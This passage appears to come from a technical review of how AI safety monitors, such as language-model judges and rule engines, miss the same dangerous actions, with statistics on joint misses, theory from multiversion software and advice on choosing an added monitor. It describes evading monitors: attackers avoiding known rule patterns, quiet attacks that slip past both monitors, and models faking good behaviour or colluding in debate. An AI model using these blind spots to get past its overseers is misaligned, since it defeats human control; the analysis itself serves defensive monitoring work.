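The rule engine combined with any one judge is more effective than all four judges together. Adding the rule engine to the four judges reduces the joint misses from 19 to 2. Because only two joint misses remain, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the effective number of independent monitors runs from 2.14 to 3.81, and the joint-miss rate could be anywhere from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 78.

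The rule engine's near-independence only partly carried over to another team's data. Yang also ran the engine and three judges on 558 risky pieces of code, and each monitor missed between 60 and 77 per cent of them. On this code, the rule engine paired with a judge was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. An operator could not have predicted this from the first 560 actions, on which every monitor was much more accurate.

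People or models wrote the study's test actions without adapting them to get past the monitors. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can avoid them, and the rule engine would then contribute nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attacks. They found that estimates made by combining separate tests of each safeguard understated how often attacks got past the whole system, wherever the data could distinguish the estimated rate from the actual one.

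*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports lower failure rates in 41,944 answers from seven models. The safeguard is each model's own training to avoid harmful answers. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 8.5 per cent of the prompts. All seven did so for 3.5 per cent of those prompts, or 0.3 per cent of all prompts.

These two figures put the models' average failure rate between 1.5 and 7.3 per cent. The lower rate applies if only one model failed on each prompt that defeated some but not all of the seven, and the higher if six did. If the models had equal failure rates, the seven would be equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.2 independent ones. The models are small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the prompts are single questions, so the result may not apply to agents. But it suggests that models' failures still overlap substantially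 when each model fails on only a few per cent of prompts.

### The missing tail estimates

No published study appears to have estimated θ in the limit, or the tail order κ, for AI monitors. Yang's counts describe only the verdicts that the monitors actually gave. Chen's 0.69, which resembles a joint tail coefficient, comes from fitting a formula to common errors and assuming that the formula holds for rare ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure based on the overlap between two models' mistakes, but such measures were designed to compare models, not to extrapolate their joint failures.

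Estimating κ requires numerical scores from several monitors on the same dangerous cases. Gorbett and colleagues' probes produce such scores, but for false claims. For real monitors, the main obstacle is having too few cases. If two judges were equivalent to 1.3 independent judges, and each missed 1 in 100 dangerous actions, they would both miss between one and two actions in a set of 560, on average.

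Researchers have begun to certify joint failure rates directly, but at much higher levels. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) chooses which language models to consult on a question so that the chance of all of them being wrong is at most 5 or 10 per cent. It measures how often all the models are wrong on a set of n labelled questions, adds a small correction, and requires the total to be at most the target. The correction is 1/(n + 1) even if the set contains no joint failures, so a target of 5 per cent needs at least 19 questions and a target of one in a million needs at least 999,999. The figure of 3 million given earlier is higher because it provides 95 per cent confidence, whereas this guarantee holds only on average over possible test sets.

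Kasa and colleagues order the models so that each one correctly answers the most questions that the previous ones missed. An operator could choose monitors the same way. They also tried adjusting the predicted rate at which all the models are wrong for the dependence observed in earlier data. In most repetitions, their validation step switched the adjustment off. All the models were wrong together on only a few questions, so the estimate of dependence was noisy, even though the target was a failure rate of several per cent.

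## Why monitors fail together and what separates their failures

Monitors can miss the same cases even if separate teams built them without contact. This can happen whenever some cases are harder than others for both teams' monitors. Eckhardt and Lee proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) for programs that different people write to the same specification, and the proof also applies to monitors.

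### Cases that are hard for both

Take one dangerous case, x. Let m₁(x) be the chance that the first team's monitor misses it, and m₂(x) the chance that the second team's does. These chances range over all the monitors each team might have produced, so m₁(x) = 0.2 means that a fifth of the first team's possible monitors would miss the case. If the teams work separately, the chance that both monitors miss case x is m₁(x) × m₂(x). Averaging this product over all dangerous cases gives

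P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one team's monitors tend to be hard for the other's. If both teams use the same methods, m₁ and m₂ are equal on every case, and the covariance becomes a variance:

P(both miss) = p² + Var(m)

The variance in difficulty across cases is positive unless every case is equally hard. Separately built monitors therefore miss the same cases more often than independent ones would, on average over the monitors the teams might have built. A particular pair can still have no misses in common.

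In the earlier mix with 5 per cent hard cases, each monitor missed 1 per cent of all cases and both missed 0.2 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.01 per cent. The other 0.19 percentage points are the covariance between their misses.

Inputs that only a small share of monitors miss can still make monitors fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical example in which about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Two programs would both fail on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times the rate expected if they failed independently. A pair of monitors with this pattern of misses would have an effective count of 1.41, and a group of five would have an effective count of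 2.5.

The common cause in the beta-factor model is the extreme end of this range of difficulty, the cases that every such monitor misses.

### Methods with different weaknesses

The covariance can be negative if the teams use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Littlewood showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberately different hardware components can also, in theory, do better than independent ones.

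Suppose half of all dangerous actions use familiar commands in an innocent-looking context, and the other half use unfamiliar commands for an obviously harmful purpose. A language-model judge misses 1.8 per cent of the first half and 0.2 per cent of the second. A rule engine does the reverse. Each misses 1 per cent overall, but only 0.0036 per cent of dangerous actions get past both, so the pair has an effective count of 2.22. Two separately built judges with the same weakness would have a count of 1.89.

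The covariance is negative only if the second monitor tends to do better where the first does worse. Using different methods is not enough to ensure this. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that the covariance cannot be negative if both miss probabilities rise with some common difficulty. For example, a probe and a rule engine work very differently, but if heavy disguise makes an action harder for both to detect, and nothing else about the action matters, they will still miss the same cases more often than chance.

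### Twenty-seven programs, then 48 more

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

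The programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of those tests too. If harm required both programs to fail, adding the Irvine program to the Virginia one would have prevented no harm.

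Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, some programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder. Another is that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so shared faults are more likely to survive. The same could happen to monitors if their developers all tune them on the same public collections of attacks.

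In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of the students. Their 69 attempts covered five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million later tests, whereas about 115 such tests would have been expected if the programs had failed independently.

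Programs from different agent systems often failed on exactly the same tests. This happened in 87 of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different systems and both had some failures. Most of the faulty programs had trouble with two conditions that required the smallest circle containing three points. Many instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Ron and colleagues also found that a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and they concluded that redundancy is useful despite the correlation. However, one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the 387 average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program.

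*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three ways of prompting. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt.

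### Attacks that are hard to notice

Detection difficulty also varies between long attacks, which lowers the effective count even if θ is the same for all of them. Suppose every attack takes 3,000 steps and a pair of monitors always has θ = 1.5. Half of the attacks are conspicuous, and each monitor has a 0.002 chance of raising an alarm at any step. The other half are quiet, and the chance is 0.0002. One monitor then raises an average of 6 alarms in a conspicuous attack and 0.6 in a quiet one.

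| | Conspicuous attacks | Quiet attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor misses | 0.25% | 54.9% | 27.6% |
| Both miss | 0.012% | 40.7% | 20.3% |
| Effective count | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.24 |

The last figure is log(0.203)/log(0.276), or 1.24. Nearly all the attacks that get past one monitor are quiet ones, which often get past the other too. Even if the two monitors' alarms were independent within each kind of attack (θ = 2), the overall count would be only 1.47.

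The variation weakens the individual monitors even more. If all attacks had the average chance of 0.0011 per step, one monitor would miss 3.7 per cent of them instead of 27.6 per cent.

Unlike in the earlier examples, the effective count depends on how long the attacks are. If the attacks took 30,000 steps, even the quiet ones would trigger several alarms on average, and the count would be 1.45. An operator therefore can't estimate θ from pooled steps and apply it to a mixture of attacks. The operator can instead count the whole attacks that get past both monitors, provided the test set has a realistic share of quiet ones.

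### Difficulty or shared origins

Monitors may miss the same cases because those cases are difficult, or because the monitors have a common origin, such as the same training data or underlying model. Recent studies disagree about how much of the overlap is due to difficulty, partly because they measure difficulty differently.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about it. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of disagreement and simulated nine judges who voted independently within each level. Difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall in the real panel's accuracy with three levels, and 13.5 per cent with ten. The increase suggests that three levels were too coarse, since items in the same level can still differ a lot in difficulty. Human disagreement may also be a poor measure of what models find hard.

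Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute far more to difficulty, which they measured by how readily the unprotected model produced each kind of harmful behaviour. Controlling for difficulty removed 71 per cent of the association between safeguards, excluding pairs that involved the guard classifier. But an attack on any of these safeguards also has to make the model behind it cooperate, so some of the association comes from the model they all protect. This measure of difficulty captures exactly that part. With a second model that resisted attacks better, difficulty explained only about half as much.

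Li compared errors at two stages of a security agent, using either the same model for both stages or a different model for each. If flaws specific to one model caused the joint errors, those errors should be more common when the same model handles both stages. Li found no such increase and attributes the remaining dependence to difficult samples. This is evidence against model-specific flaws as the cause, but it doesn't rule out flaws that all the models acquired from similar training data, because samples that trigger shared flaws would also look difficult.

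Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, used a stricter test. For each pair among 18 models from six families, they measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other 16 models got it wrong, then simulated how often the pair would fail together if difficulty were the only link. They found a statistically significant excess of joint failures over the simulation. Since any weakness common to all 18 models counts as difficulty, the excess must come from something that only some of the models share.

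The percentages from these studies can't be compared directly, because Kohli explains a loss of accuracy, while Alotaibi and Ahmed explain an association between safeguards that faced separately designed attacks. There is also no sharp line between the two causes. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a case is hard if a large share of a particular population of programmers gets it wrong, so another population might find the same case easy.

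An operator needs to know what would make the case easier. Transliterated Telugu, the opening example, may defeat every classifier trained mainly on English, but someone who reads Telugu could understand it at once, and more suitable training data would help. Training would not help with the earlier command that reads the same in production and on a test copy, because the monitor needs information about where the command will run.

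To find out why monitors miss the same cases, an operator can give those cases to an expert, first with only the evidence the monitors had and then with fuller records. If the expert recognises the danger from the original evidence, a monitor with a different origin may do so too. If only the fuller records reveal it, the monitors need better evidence. If the expert still can't tell, adding monitors probably won't help, and the operator may have to restrict the action itself.

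### What may separate failures

Buying monitors from different companies is an obvious way to diversify, but it may change less than it seems to. Ghanem distinguishes six things that two AI systems can have in common:

- training data
- the underlying model or its ancestors
- training procedures and vendor
- tools and instructions
- the method of checking
- the standard they check against

Changing the vendor mainly affects the third and part of the second. Different companies' models typically still learn from overlapping public data.

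A monitor may also share a blind spot with the agent it watches. Ghanem proposes a test for cases where one model writes code and another reviews it. The operator divides the reviewer's miss rate on the first model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If a reviewer misses 6 per cent of the first model's flaws and 2 per cent of the others, the ratio is 3, a sign that the two models have related weaknesses. The two sets of flaws should be similar in kind and difficulty. Otherwise, the ratio could be high because the first model's flaws are harder to find.

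Monitors can also differ in the evidence they use. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors reading the same evidence tend to fail together. A second monitor that checks a command against the company's list of production servers may therefore be more useful than one that rereads the agent's explanation.

Checks that don't rely on machine learning have different weaknesses. A rule that blocks all deletions on production servers applies however innocent the agent's explanation sounds, but it will miss a deletion made through a tool the rule's author forgot. Ghanem argues that deterministic checks and formal proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. They offer no protection against other faults. This fits Yang's finding that a rule engine was nearly independent of language-model judges on one set of actions but much less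 so on another.

Dung and Mai considered seven techniques for making AI systems safe and judged which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. Most of these techniques shape a model's behaviour instead of monitoring it, but one could compare monitors in the same way.

Three techniques share almost all their failure conditions: training a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, and on a weaker supervisor's labels. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail if, for example, a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. Combining them would therefore add little protection under those conditions.

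Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and adjusts them. Debate is vulnerable to collusion between the two systems, which doesn't affect representation engineering. A model that feigns good behaviour early on can undermine representation engineering, but debate might expose it. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly defeats both is dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training but learns the wrong lessons for new situations. This condition also threatens every other technique they considered except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

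Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the entries in their table are judgements, not measured failure rates. Counting shared conditions also doesn't measure how often they occur. A single condition that defeats two monitors in 1 in 1,000 cases matters more than six that each do so in 1 in a million. A similar table for monitors would be most useful for deciding which cases to test.

### Choosing the next monitor

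The cases that the existing monitors all miss show which new monitor would help most. Let c be the share of these joint misses that a candidate also misses. Then

new joint-miss rate = c × old joint-miss rate

A candidate with the same miss rate p as the other monitors raises the effective count by log(c)/log(p). An independent candidate has c = p, so it adds 1.

In the earlier example, three monitors jointly missed 30 of 20,000 dangerous cases. Suppose the operator has three candidates for a fourth:

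| Candidate | Misses, all cases | Misses, the 30 joint misses | New joint-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge built on a model already in use | 1% | 24 | 0.0012 |
| Judge from another model family | 1% | 15 | 0.00075 |
| Rule engine | 20% | 6 | 0.0003 |

The rule engine is the best monitor to add, even though it is by far the least accurate overall. Most of its misses don't matter, because another monitor catches them. The two judges would raise the effective count by only 0.05 and 0.15, but the operator would have chosen one of them if selecting by overall accuracy.

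A first comparison takes little compute, since the candidates only have to score the 30 joint misses. The operator also has to check their false alarms on harmless actions, at the same thresholds used for the misses. Only alarms on actions that no existing monitor flags cause additional interruptions. For a fair comparison, the operator sets the candidates' thresholds so that each adds the same number of interruptions.

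Thirty joint misses are enough to distinguish the rule engine from the first judge. The 95 per cent interval for the share that the candidate also misses is 8 to 39 per cent for the rule engine and 61 to 92 per cent for the judge. With many candidates, though, the best one can look better than it is by chance. If ten candidates each miss half of all such cases, independently of one another, the best will typically miss only about 11 of the 30. The operator should therefore confirm the choice on new joint misses.

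Candidates may also catch the same misses as each other. Two that each catch half of the joint misses could together catch anywhere from half to all of them, so an operator who wants to add two monitors should compare pairs. Choosing them one at a time is simpler, but only six joint misses would remain after adding the rule engine, so the operator would need more cases before choosing a fifth monitor.
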